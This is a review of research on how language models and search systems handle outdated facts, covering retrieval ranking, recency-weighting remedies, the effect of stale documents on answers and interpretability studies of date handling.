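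Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied outdated answers. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff stated by any of the models' developers. The facts included athletes' clubs, company revenues, deaths and drug labels. Each had an old value and a current one, so they could separate outdated answers from other errors. Some prompts were open questions, others were requests to check a claim or a list of claims, and all included the date.

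The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's own web search. Luna searched in all 1,747 tests of changed facts, but in 53.6% of them it didn't open any pages.

In one test, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, with Chriss's name in the query. It received 18 results, opened none of them, and said he was, citing an old article on the site. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The search terms may have contributed to the error, since a query containing the old name tends to match pages from before the change.

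Next, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and five open models, one of them in two configurations, an identical list of ten search results for each fact. The list always included a page with the current value. Pooled over all seven configurations, the error rates were:

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers whose cited page contradicted them |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
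| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The difference was largest in sports. Among the open models, 20.2% of the snippet-only answers about athletes were outdated, compared with one in 48 of those that cited an opened page. This is partly because the search results often included both the old and the current club. The current club appeared for 72% of the athletes and the old club for 70%. For drug labels, only 8% of the result lists contained the new text, so a model usually had to open the page to find it.

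Part of the correlation in the pooled rates may come from differences between models. Qwen3-8b, the least accurate on open questions, answered without opening a page in 76% of its tests, compared with under 3% for gpt-oss-120b. It therefore contributed a large share of the answers based only on search snippets. The search tool also matters. Luna answered without opening a page in only 9.9% of these tests, far less often than with OpenAI's own search.

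A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading the page helps. Researchers asked three models whether each of 50 claims naming an athlete's former club was accurate. In one condition, the models had to find the right page in the search results. In the other, the prompt already included the athlete's Wikipedia page.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim, search results | Accepted the outdated claim, page in prompt |
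|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma-4-31b did not open a page in any of its 14 failures. Putting the page in the prompt meant the models didn't have to choose the right result or decide to open it, so the experiment cannot show which step mattered more. It does show that the models could have avoided most of these errors by reading a page that was already in the list of results.

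When the researchers asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A user who followed the link from an outdated answer would usually have noticed that the answer was outdated. In the PayPal case, the link would not have helped, because the old article matched Luna's answer.

With search, the seven configurations correctly answered 86–95% of the open questions they did not decline, and Luna scored 93.5% with OpenAI's own search. These results are much better than Kale's, but Kale tested mostly older models, allowed only two searches and did not state the date in the prompt. Accuracy may be lower in everyday use than Walters and colleagues found. Most of their prompts required a final line with a fixed verdict, and in a separate check without search, adding that line made Luna 17.5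 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim. Luna was also the only proprietary model they tested, so the results may not apply to the larger models that many people use.

### When the old answer wins anyway

Qwen3-8b accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims even with the correct page in its prompt. To investigate such failures, the researchers tracked how the model's preferred answer developed across its layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activations at any layer into scores for the next word, as if the model had to answer at that point.

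They wrote two prompts for each athlete. Both contained a short fact sheet that named the old club, and one also contained the athlete's current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. Comparing the scores under the two prompts shows how much the page raised the new club's score and lowered the old club's.

For the footballer Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, the page raised Barcelona's score in qwen3-8b by 15.6 at the second-to-last layer and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0, and the model answered Barcelona. In the 40 cases where qwen3-8b gave the new club, the page raised that club's score by an average of 9.5 over the upper third of the layers and lowered the old club's by 7.4. In the 13 cases where the model kept the old club, the changes were only 3.4 and 2.4.

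In those failures, the new club typically ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few layers. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. So the page affected the models even when they failed, but it did not lower the old club's score enough.

Because the experiment's fact sheet stated the old club, the model may have been repeating the prompt rather than something it learned in training. The researchers also only read the scores and did not change the activations to test whether the late reversal causes the wrong answer.

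A model normally reads the question before the retrieved pages, so the researchers tried repeating the full prompt after each opened page. This corrected 41 of 157 failed checks in which a model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. They reran only the failed checks, so a few might have passed on a second try without the repeated prompt.

### Stored copies and unread text

When a system opens a page, it may read a stored copy rather than the current version. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own web pages, put a unique code in each, and asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about them. They could tell whether a service had fetched a page afresh or reused a stored copy by comparing the answers with their server logs.

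All three services reused pages they had fetched for one user to answer other users' questions. They largely ignored the standard instruction that websites use to limit how long a copy may be reused. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, and nothing in the answer showed the copy's age. The services also stored failed attempts to load a page, so the page could stay out of answers even after its owner fixed it.

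A service may not read the whole page either. No service read text that appears only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page, so a correction further down would never reach the model.

How much the age of a stored copy matters depends on the question. The delays Chen and colleagues measured would rarely affect a question about a chief executive who took office months ago. But a copy of a news site saved on the evening of 2 January would have contained nothing about the raid on Caracas the next day.

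## How search ranking selects outdated documents

In the tests by Walters and colleagues, the list of results always included a page with the current value. An ordinary search may not return one. The system has to pick a handful of passages out of thousands or millions. Engineers designed its two main tools, similarity search and re-ranking, to find text on the right subject, and whether that text is still true has little effect on what either selects.

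### Why similarity search ignores time

Similarity search usually compares the embeddings of the question and a passage by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The formula doesn't include a document's date, so the 30-day and 60-day versions of the policy document score almost the same.

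*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks outdated statements first, using 468 facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, the store holds a statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team contains his name, which appears in both statements, but not the name of either team. Overall, similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions and the current one for 46%. BM25, a standard formula that scores shared words, put an outdated version first for 59%. The store held 995 statements, about two per fact, so picking a version at random would have done roughly as well as similarity search.

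Murshed generated the statements from templates, so the old and new versions were about equally detailed. Real pages often differ in detail, and the older one may have more text on the subject. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the footballer Jeredy Hilterman's latest club. The correct passage, from July 2025, is a two-sentence introduction that mentions Arminia Bielefeld. An outdated passage from March 2022 has far more about clubs and transfers, including his debut, a two-year contract with Emmen and a move to NAC Breda.

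Putting dates into the embeddings does not fully solve the problem. *DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) proves that the similarity between two dates is not enough on its own to determine which came first. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so comparing January with March gives the same number as comparing March with January. A rule that uses only this number gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. A system can still compare each date with a third one, such as today's. It can also store the dates as ordinary numbers and subtract them, as most of the remedies below do.

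### Nineteen re-rankers and one correct passage

A re-ranker processes the question and a passage together, so it could in principle take account of dates that similarity search misses. An and colleagues tested 19 re-rankers released between 2020 and May 2025. They built the test in four steps:

1. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended, and kept those that had changed since January 2020.
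2. For each fact, they found a Wikipedia version with the latest value in its summary box and an older version with a different value.
3. They wrote each question in two forms. One asks outright for "the most recent person" to coach Tottenham Hotspur, for example, while the other asks who "is handling" the coaching and leaves the rest to the tense.
4. They collected two kinds of wrong passages: sections of the current page that lack the answer, and outdated passages from older versions or from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They kept the 50 that an embedding model scored as closest to the question.

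This produced 3,658 questions in each form, each with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones. Every question and passage had a timestamp. When three people checked 200 of the questions, their majority choice matched the intended passage 98.5% of the time.

The main score was average precision. When a question has only one correct passage, this equals 1 divided by that passage's rank, so first place scores 100%, second 50% and tenth 10%. Averaged over all the questions, the re-rankers scored between 24% and 66%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored highest, with 66% on questions that explicitly asked for the latest value and 59% on those that did not. Thirteen of the 19 re-rankers did better on the questions that did not explicitly ask, so words like "most recent" did not reliably help.

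A re-ranker with a middling score can still place the correct passage near the top. GPT-4o averaged just under 50%, the score it would get by always ranking the correct passage second, yet it ranked that passage in the top five for 99% of the outright questions. A system that passes on five passages would therefore nearly always include the correct one, usually with a wrong one above it. MonoT5, the oldest re-ranker, placed the correct passage in the top five for only 41% of these questions.

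An and colleagues also looked at the wrong passages that each re-ranker placed above the correct one. Between 84% and 98% of these were outdated, and they conclude that re-rankers are strongly biased towards older, more detailed text. But this figure means little without the share of outdated passages among all 50 wrong candidates, which they do not report. If 45 of the 50 were outdated, about 90% of the wrong passages placed above the correct one would be outdated even if the re-ranker ignored dates. A share that high is plausible because the up-to-date wrong passages can come only from other sections of one page, while the outdated ones come from older versions of that page and from an entire 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

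The re-rankers all had the same candidates, so the candidates can't explain the differences between them. Qwen3-Reranker-8B had one of the highest shares of errors in which it chose an outdated passage, 96% on one form of the questions and 98% on the other. An and colleagues regard this as a weakness in handling time. It could also reflect skill, because a re-ranker that correctly rejects sections without an answer can only err by choosing an outdated passage.

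A later experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. When the researchers added a term based only on dates to Qwen3-Reranker-8B's scores, its average precision on facts that change over time rose from 62% to 78%, so many of its errors must have involved passages of the wrong age.

### A pull towards newer dates

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, used seven language models as re-rankers on 129 questions from two standard test collections. Each model first ranked 100 passages per question. The researchers then added an invented publication date to every passage, from 1926 for the first-ranked passage, 1927 for the second, and so on to 2025 for the last. They changed nothing else and had the model rank the passages again.

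Passages that looked newer rose in the rankings. The average date of the top ten passages shifted later by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the collection, and one passage moved by 95 places. Rankings by Meta's small LLaMA3-8B changed the most, while those by larger models generally changed less.

Each place in the list corresponds to one year. The maximum possible shift in the top ten's average date was 90 years, which would have required the bottom ten passages to replace the top ten. Replacing the tenth passage with the 58th and keeping the other nine would produce a shift of 4.8 years. Some of that shift may not be due to the dates. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so any change in its membership, even a random one, makes the average later. A second run with the same date on every passage would have measured this effect, but Fang and colleagues report none.

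In their second, more convincing test, they showed four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant and asked which was better. They then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The models reversed their choice in 9% (Qwen2.5-72B) to 25% (LLaMA3-8B) of pairs.

The two studies are compatible. If most of FRESCO's wrong candidates are outdated, most errors will involve outdated passages even for a re-ranker that slightly favours newer ones. In the pairs, the passages were also about equally good, so a small preference for newer dates could determine which ranked higher, whereas in FRESCO the outdated passage may match the question much better than the current one. Suppose a re-ranker scores passages on content and adds 0.03 for a newer date. A new passage with a content score of 0.79 would outrank an old one with 0.80, but a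 new passage with 0.80 would still rank below an old one with 0.90.

On this reading, a re-ranker gives dates a small and fairly constant weight, which is too much for a question where age is irrelevant and too little for one about a current office-holder. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so a difference in models cannot fully explain the different results. The size of the gaps between dates may also matter, since Fang and colleagues compared dates decades apart, whereas FRESCO's facts had changed within a few years.

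The preference for newer dates also lets publishers raise their pages' ranking without improving the pages. Fang and colleagues note that most web page updates are minor edits that don't change the substance but still reset the "last updated" date.

### Filtering by date

The simplest remedy is to discard passages from the wrong period before ranking the rest. This works well when the question names a period and the documents have reliable dates. But many passages describe time only vaguely. When Chen, Chen and Chen replaced exact dates with phrases such as "in the early 20th century", three search methods retrieved the right passage 7% to 18% less often.

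The DeFuzzRAG system uses a small language model to estimate the period that each retrieved passage covers. It then keeps the passages whose period overlaps with the one in the question, and searches further if too few remain. In one example, the question was about Cold War events before 1975. Three of the first five passages covered the late 1970s or the 1980s, and the filter removed them. It kept one about the 1970s and one comparing Cold War alliances with those of the Napoleonic era, because the model had assigned that passage the years 1799 to 1991. On 1,000 test questions, the method raised the rate of finding the right passage by 15.7%.

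Filtering documents by age is harder when a question is about the present, because the question does not indicate how old a valid document may be. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 14-month-old record still correctly named the world's richest person, so discarding everything more than a year old would have removed the correct entry.

### Adding recency to the score

Instead of excluding old documents, a system can lower their scores gradually. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a weighted sum of similarity and recency, much like the one in Chronos. The recency part halves after a fixed number of days, called the half-life. With a half-life of 180 days and Grofsky's default weights, the formula is

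score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age / 180 days)

Suppose someone asks how long a passport stays valid, and the search finds three pages:

| Page | Similarity | Age | Similarity part | Recency part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old official page on the rule | 0.86 | 3 years | 0.602 | 0.004 | 0.61 |
| New official page on the rule | 0.80 | 10 days | 0.560 | 0.289 | 0.85 |
| News item about passport queues | 0.60 | 10 days | 0.420 | 0.289 | 0.71 |

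If the rule has just changed, the formula works as intended by ranking the new official page first, although the old one is more similar to the question. But the barely relevant news item also outranks the old page. If the rule has not changed and there is no new official page, the news item ranks first, ahead of a page that is still valid. Any ten-day-old page with a similarity above 0.45 would outrank the old page.

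With this half-life, the recency part of the formula almost vanishes after three years, so the formula barely distinguishes a three-year-old page from a ten-year-old one. That distinction may be the one that matters for a rule that changes once a decade. A longer half-life would help with such rules but would be useless for news.

Grofsky's tests show how sensitive the method is to these settings. On 849,579 computer login records, the default weights and a half-life of 14 days never brought the newest relevant record into the top ten. A recency weight of 0.7 and a half-life of three days did so for both test queries. Another test used 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities and five queries, such as one for the latest SQL injection flaws:

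| Ranking method | Newest relevant record in top ten | Relevant records among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 0 of 5 queries | 84% |
| Recency weight 0.3 | 2 of 5 | 76% |
| Recency weight 0.7 | 3 of 5 | 68% |

Five queries are too few for precise estimates, but as in the passport example, the results were newer and fewer of them were relevant. The test also showed that the newest relevant record was among the 50 most similar records for only one of the five queries. For privilege escalation, a type of flaw that gives an attacker extra permissions, it ranked 2,173rd. A re-ranker that receives only the 50 most similar records cannot promote a record outside that set, so the first search must also take recency into account.

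Another option is to let similarity choose the candidates and use dates only to order them. In Murshed's test, taking the two most similar statements and putting the newer one first raised the share of correct first results from 46% to 93%, compared with 78% for a weighted sum. In the passport example with all three pages, this method would compare only the two official pages, so the news item could not rank first. Murshed's data suited the method, though, because there were about two statements per fact, every date was right, and the latest statement was always the true one. The older statement also usually stayed among the top results, and a better first result did not always lead to a better answer.

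### What recency costs on stable facts

A system has no advance information about whether a question concerns something that changes. An and colleagues therefore tested several remedies both on questions from FRESCO and on Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary search queries, which they used to represent facts that do not change.

One of the remedies was TempRALM, which Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, had proposed for collections with several versions of the same content. It adds a second number to the relevance score, and that number grows as the date of the document gets closer to the date of the question. An and colleagues applied it and the other remedies to Qwen3-Reranker-8B, with these results for average precision:

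| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62% | 61% |
| TempRALM | 78% | 40% |
| FreshPrompt (examples in the prompt) | 58% | 61% |
| MRAG (relevance multiplied by a time score) | 78% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on single passages | 76% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on whole lists | 68% | 62% |
| Tuned instruction, strongest on changing facts | 79% | 59% |
| Tuned instruction, balanced | 78% | 61% |

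TempRALM gained 15 points on changing facts, before rounding, and lost 21 on stable ones. These results show the trade-off from the passport example on real questions. The loss is probably larger than it would be in practice, because the researchers gave the stable questions and their passages random timestamps, so a preference for closer dates could only add noise. Real dates would not be arbitrary, though a newer page about a stable fact might be slightly better or worse than an older one.

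MRAG received the same random dates and lost only two points. It splits the question into its subject and its time requirement, scores each passage on both, and multiplies the scores instead of adding them. An irrelevant passage therefore scores low overall even if its time score is high, whereas adding the scores would let a high time score make up for poor relevance.

A search system can also vary the weight it gives to recency depending on the question. *TimelyRAG* (2026) describes a system that uses a simple rule to set this weight for each query, and reports tests on laws, university and company documents, and terms of service. The system's ranking score was up to 25% higher than BM25's on the university documents and up to 29% higher than an embedding model's on terms of service.

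### Instructions and fine-tuning

Newer re-rankers accept a written instruction along with the question. The default instruction for Qwen3-Reranker-8B is to retrieve relevant passages that answer a web search query, with no mention of time. Some of its errors in FRESCO may therefore come from the lack of an instruction to prefer current information.

An and colleagues used a language model to search for better re-ranking instructions. The model examined cases in which a wrong passage had outranked the correct one, suggested what was missing from the instruction and rewrote it. It also combined pairs of instructions with different strengths. After each of ten rounds, the researchers kept up to four instructions that no other had beaten on both sets of questions. Under the instruction that did best on changing facts, the re-ranker must look for the latest data "as of the query's timestamp"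 and filter out outdated information.

The balanced instruction matched TempRALM on changing facts without reducing performance on stable ones. This is probably because the re-ranker processes the instruction together with the question, so it can give the date more weight when the question is about something that changes, while TempRALM applies the same formula to every question. The wording must suit the model, though. FreshPrompt, which adds worked examples to the prompt, made Qwen3-Reranker-8B worse on changing facts but raised a much smaller re-ranker from 16% to 21%. The best tuned instruction reached only 22% on that small model, so a good instruction cannot make up for a weak re-ranker.

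Fine-tuning on single passages did nearly as well as the tuned instructions, but it requires access to the model's parameters and labelled examples of both kinds of question. Both methods were tuned on FRESCO's question templates and Wikipedia passages, so they may do less well on documents that state dates differently or not at all.

### Removing only what a newer document contradicts

The remedies so far depend on a document's age, but an old page does harm only if something in it has changed. *Re3* (2025) warned of "indiscriminate recency bias". A later paper from the same team, also titled *Re3* (Cao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), describes a two-part system that looks for the change itself.

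The first part changes the embeddings. The system extracts any year, month and day from the question and from each passage and converts them into numbers, placing months on a circle so that December is next to January. Missing parts of a date count as zero. A small network uses these numbers to strengthen, weaken or shift parts of the ordinary embedding. The training data also included passages that matched a question in everything except the time, and the system learned to score them lower.

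The second part filters the results. In one pass, a small language model extracts facts from all the retrieved passages. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as a player, "plays for" and a club. When passages give different values for the same subject and relation, the system chooses the value from the most recently published passage. A passage gets +1 for supporting the chosen value, −1 for supporting a different one and 0 for neither, and the system removes passages with a negative score. An old page stays in the results if no newer page contradicts it. In the passport example, the news item would displace the old official page only if it gave a different period of validity.

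Cao and colleagues tested Re3 on several collections, including American weather forecasts, where forecasters repeatedly issue new predictions for the same day. Re3 answered 87% of the weather questions correctly, compared with 50% for the same embedding model without Re3 and 36% for TempRALM. Their breakdown suggests that most of the improvement came from the new embeddings, which find forecasts for the right day, although the researchers say the gap shows the need for the filter, which removes superseded forecasts. Accuracy was 84.5% with only the new embeddings and 54% with only the filter.

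The filter also had a modest effect on a benchmark of outdated documents whose questions contain no dates, raising accuracy from 59% to 63%. The gain may have been small partly because every system in the comparison already received the publication dates and instructions to prefer the most recent documents, which left the filter less to correct. The filter added 1.7 seconds per question, but the answering model then had 58% less text to process and finished 0.9 seconds sooner.

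Re3 relies on the assumption that the latest record is correct. Cao and colleagues limit this assumption to authoritative sources and questions about the present, and they advise relaxing or switching off the filter for questions such as "What was last week's forecast?" The assumption is reasonable for forecasts from a single weather service. On the open web, however, a site may put a new date on an old biography that still lists a player's former club. The filter would then treat the former club as the latest value and remove the correct page from the month of the transfer. To avoid that, the index would have to record when each statement applied as well as when it was published.

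## How an outdated document changes a model's answer

A re-ranker may give the model an outdated document, alone or with a current one. Researchers have studied how models use such documents by choosing which documents the model receives, so that a failed search could not cause a wrong answer.

### Current, outdated, both or neither

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared the answers that models give with a current passage, an outdated one, both or neither. They needed many questions whose answers had recently changed, and built them from monthly copies of Wikipedia:

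1. They compared each article's successive copies from June to November 2024 and listed the sentences that had changed, about 3.7 million pairs.
2. Simple rules removed spelling corrections and similar edits. A small model, trained on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled, then removed most of the remaining pairs in which no fact had changed. About 134,000 pairs were left.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a question for each pair with two short answers, one from the old sentence and one from the new, and checked the result.
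4. If a fact changed again in a later month, the model wrote a new answer, and the researchers kept the previous one as outdated.

This produced 96,124 questions. One was "Who is Master of the Horse?", a post in the British royal household. The answer was Lord de Mauley in the June copy of the article and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy.

The researchers tested three open models on 10,000 of the questions. They included the current date and the date of each passage in the prompt, and told the model to give an up-to-date answer or reply "Unsure". For every row of the table except the first, the prompt also included two passages on the same subject that don't answer the question. Where the percentages add up to less than 100, the model declined to answer the remaining questions.

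| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% right, 29% wrong | 4% right, 15% wrong | 1% right, 2% wrong |
| Current | 93% right, 4% wrong | 89% right, 5% wrong | 77% right, 4% wrong |
| Current and outdated | 81% right, 15% wrong | 69% right, 19% wrong | 54% right, 20% wrong |
| Outdated | 14% right, 81% wrong | 12% right, 77% wrong | 8% right, 69% wrong |

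Ouyang and colleagues conclude that an outdated passage is worse than none, but this depends on how answers are scored. The share of right answers was slightly higher with an outdated passage than with no passage, perhaps because the other two passages sometimes helped. But the models mostly declined to answer without a passage and mostly answered wrongly with an outdated one. Because the researchers' score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for "Unsure", the outdated passage scored far lower.

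However, a careful person with only the outdated passage would probably have given the same answer as the models in the last row. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before any of these changes, and the passage was at most a few months old.

The third row is a fairer test, because the right answer was in the prompt with a later date next to it. Adding one outdated passage still lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the 1,000 questions it was given, GPT-4o fell from 93% to 79%.

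The order of the passages also affected accuracy. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 70B answered 90% of the questions correctly when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen did better with the current passage last, answering 70% correctly, compared with 42% when it came first. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by using the same order for all models.

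Both passages came from the same article and were nearly identical apart from the changed fact, so the model couldn't use style or source to choose between them. On the web, old and new pages usually differ in many ways.

### A misquoted figure

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a blog post by Rashtchian and Juan (2025), reports that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any documents and 66.1% with insufficient context, meaning documents that lack the necessary information or are inconclusive or contradictory. People sometimes mistakenly cite this rise as evidence of the harm outdated documents do, and misattribute it to *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper Rashtchian and Juan co-wrote.

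An outdated page usually doesn't fit that description, because Joren and colleagues count context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even if that answer is incorrect. A page that clearly names a former chief executive would normally count as sufficient. The two percentages also cover different questions, since the first is for all questions in the test and the second is only for those with insufficient documents, which may have been harder.

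The research does support a related point from *HoH*, that models decline questions less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them.

### Correct answers that a document overturned

Most of the models in *HoH* didn't know the current answer to begin with, but Ahmed and colleagues tested models that did. They call it stale-document poisoning when a model answers a question correctly on its own but gets it wrong after reading an outdated document that nobody has tampered with.

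Their 317 cases, which they call knowledge reversals, comprise 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy. In one of the medical cases, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. For each model, the researchers first asked every question without a document and kept the set E of questions it got right. The poisoning rate is

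P = (number of questions in E that the model gets wrong with the outdated document) / (number of questions in E)

Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, answered 64 medical questions correctly on its own. When given an outdated document and told to follow it, the model got 58 of them wrong, a poisoning rate of 91%.

The instruction read, in part, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". To separate the instruction's effect from the document's, the researchers tried four versions of the prompt on the medical questions. They gave the document either a neutral label, "Retrieved documentation from" and the year, or the label "Most current retrieved documentation".

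| Label on the document | Instruction to follow it | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" | No | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral | Yes | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 66% | 76% |

The first row is the best guide to the effect of an outdated document by itself, and is based on 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen. In the other three fields, a document with a neutral label and no instruction overturned 15–17% of Llama's correct answers and 29–44% of Qwen's.

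The higher rates partly reflect models following the user's instruction to prefer the document, which some developers include to stop models from relying on memory. The "most current" label is false for these documents. It clearly affected Qwen's answers when there was no such instruction, but had little effect on Llama's.

Larger models were not consistently safer. With the instruction and the false label, the rates across four models and four fields ranged from 17%, for Llama 70B on software, to 91%, for the same model on medicine. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly on its own, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not say which prompt GPT-5.5 received. It probably included the instruction, because they report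 this result alongside others that used it and describe that wording as standard in their behavioural tests. If so, the result does not show how often GPT-5.5 would follow an outdated page without the instruction.

A model may already have learned both the older and newer versions of a fact, which would make it easier for one sentence to change which version it gives. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* that some open models had learned a newer fact but gave the older one by default. Adding a date to the prompt led the models to give the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases.

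The researchers also replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones and kept the instruction the same. Six open models then correctly answered 97–100% of the questions they had previously got wrong, and no right answer became wrong. This shows that the models can use a document, but not that they trust current documents more than outdated ones, because the current documents corrected wrong answers, whereas the outdated ones contradicted right answers. Testing whether a model takes account of validity requires keeping the document the same.

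Each document was a single line giving a year and a recommendation, with no author, reason or surrounding text. A real guideline has more clues to its age, such as a version number or a notice at the top, but it also has arguments and references that might make it more convincing. The rates could therefore be too high or too low for real pages. An automatic judge graded the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample of 200, though only on 84% of those about platform policy.

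### Noticing that a document is old

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model resists a document that it recognises as outdated. They showed two small models each medical recommendation with its date and the date of the question, and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain.

Qwen 7B labelled 86 of the 87 current recommendations current. Of the 87 outdated ones, it labelled 76 uncertain and only one superseded. Llama 8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the current ones, so its result on the outdated ones partly reflects a general tendency to label recommendations superseded.

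Both models often answered incorrectly even when they had judged the document superseded or uncertain. In a separate prompt that told them to follow the document, Llama got 35 of 53 questions wrong where it had called the document superseded, and Qwen got 36 of 49 wrong where it had called the document uncertain. This second prompt did not include the model's earlier verdict. A system that asks for a verdict first and then removes the doubtful documents might do better, though with Llama 8B it would also remove almost half of the current ones.

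### The same document on two dates

The central experiment uses 50 cases in which an official source shows when the old advice stopped applying. In each case, the model sees the same outdated document, question and two answer choices twice, with only the question date changed. The old answer is right on the earlier date but wrong on the later one. For a document on the *Chevron* doctrine, the earlier date would fall before the June 2024 ruling that overturned the doctrine, and the later date after it.

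Ahmed and colleagues measure the difference with what they call the applicability gap:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

R is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer. It is measured once with a question date on which the document is valid and once with a date on which it has been superseded. The gap between the two values is 100% for a model that always gives the old answer on the first date and never on the second. The gap is 0 for a model that ignores the date, whether it always follows the document or never does, so a low gap does not by itself mean that the model gave many outdated answers.

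One version of the prompt gave the model only the document date and the question date. Two other versions also showed when the document stopped applying, in a sentence or in a small table. None of them included an instruction to follow the document.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 18% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 30% | 28% |
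| Qwen2.5 72B | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 94% | 100% |

Qwen 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50 cases with only the dates, and in all 50 with the end date. Llama 70B switched in 7 cases with only the dates, 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the low scores in the first column as a failure to work out from ordinary dates whether a document still applies, but the scores also reflect missing knowledge. A document's age does not show whether it still applies, so the model has to know from its training when the rule changed. It may not have learned that date even if it knows the current rule, and some of the changes are recent.

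When a document gives an end date, the model has only to compare two dates. The large models did this almost perfectly, but the small ones mostly failed, even though the text nearly stated the answer. A developer using a small model cannot assume that it will apply an end date correctly, and may do better to have ordinary software compare the dates and remove expired documents before the model receives them.

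The test was also easier than everyday use in one way, because the model chose between two answers and one was always right. In a free answer, it could have mentioned both rules or neither.

### Swapping the date inside the model

To see how the question date influences the answer, Ahmed and colleagues swapped activations (the numbers a model computes for each piece of text as it processes a prompt) between paired prompts that differed only in that date. For each large model, they used up to 20 pairs in which the model had preferred the old answer on the earlier date and the new answer on the later date.

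The researchers ran the prompt with the later date, when the document was outdated. At the position of the question date, they replaced the activations with those from the prompt with the earlier date. The visible text still gave the later date, but the old answer became more likely than the new one, as if the document were still valid. The reverse swap shifted the model's output back towards the new answer.

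The swap changed the difference between the two answers' scores by 23.1 in Qwen 72B and by 7.8 in Llama 70B. A change of 7.8 multiplies the odds of the old answer by about 2,500. The same swap at the document's date, which was identical in both prompts, changed the difference by less than 0.05.

Swapping the activations at the very start of the model's processing has almost exactly as large an effect as changing the date in the text. This is less surprising than it looks, because the activations at that point contain little more than the date itself, so swapping them is nearly equivalent to typing a different date.

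By layer 39 in Llama, 75% of the date's effect had reached the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. In Qwen, 80% had reached it by layer 63. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on other parts of the text, accounted for most of this transfer early on.

The researchers then identified the attention components that contributed most and tested them on other tasks. The same components helped the models compare two ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. This suggests that the models use a general mechanism for comparing quantities rather than a special one for expiry. That would fit the results of the previous experiment, since a model with no end date has nothing to compare the question date with. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers confirmed the components on only ten cases per model.

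### When two versions compete

In those experiments, the model had one document. Dates can have a much larger effect when it has two that disagree, as Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*. They gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with the date of its last revision and the date a program collected it. Only the revision date is relevant, because text that a program collects today may still be old.

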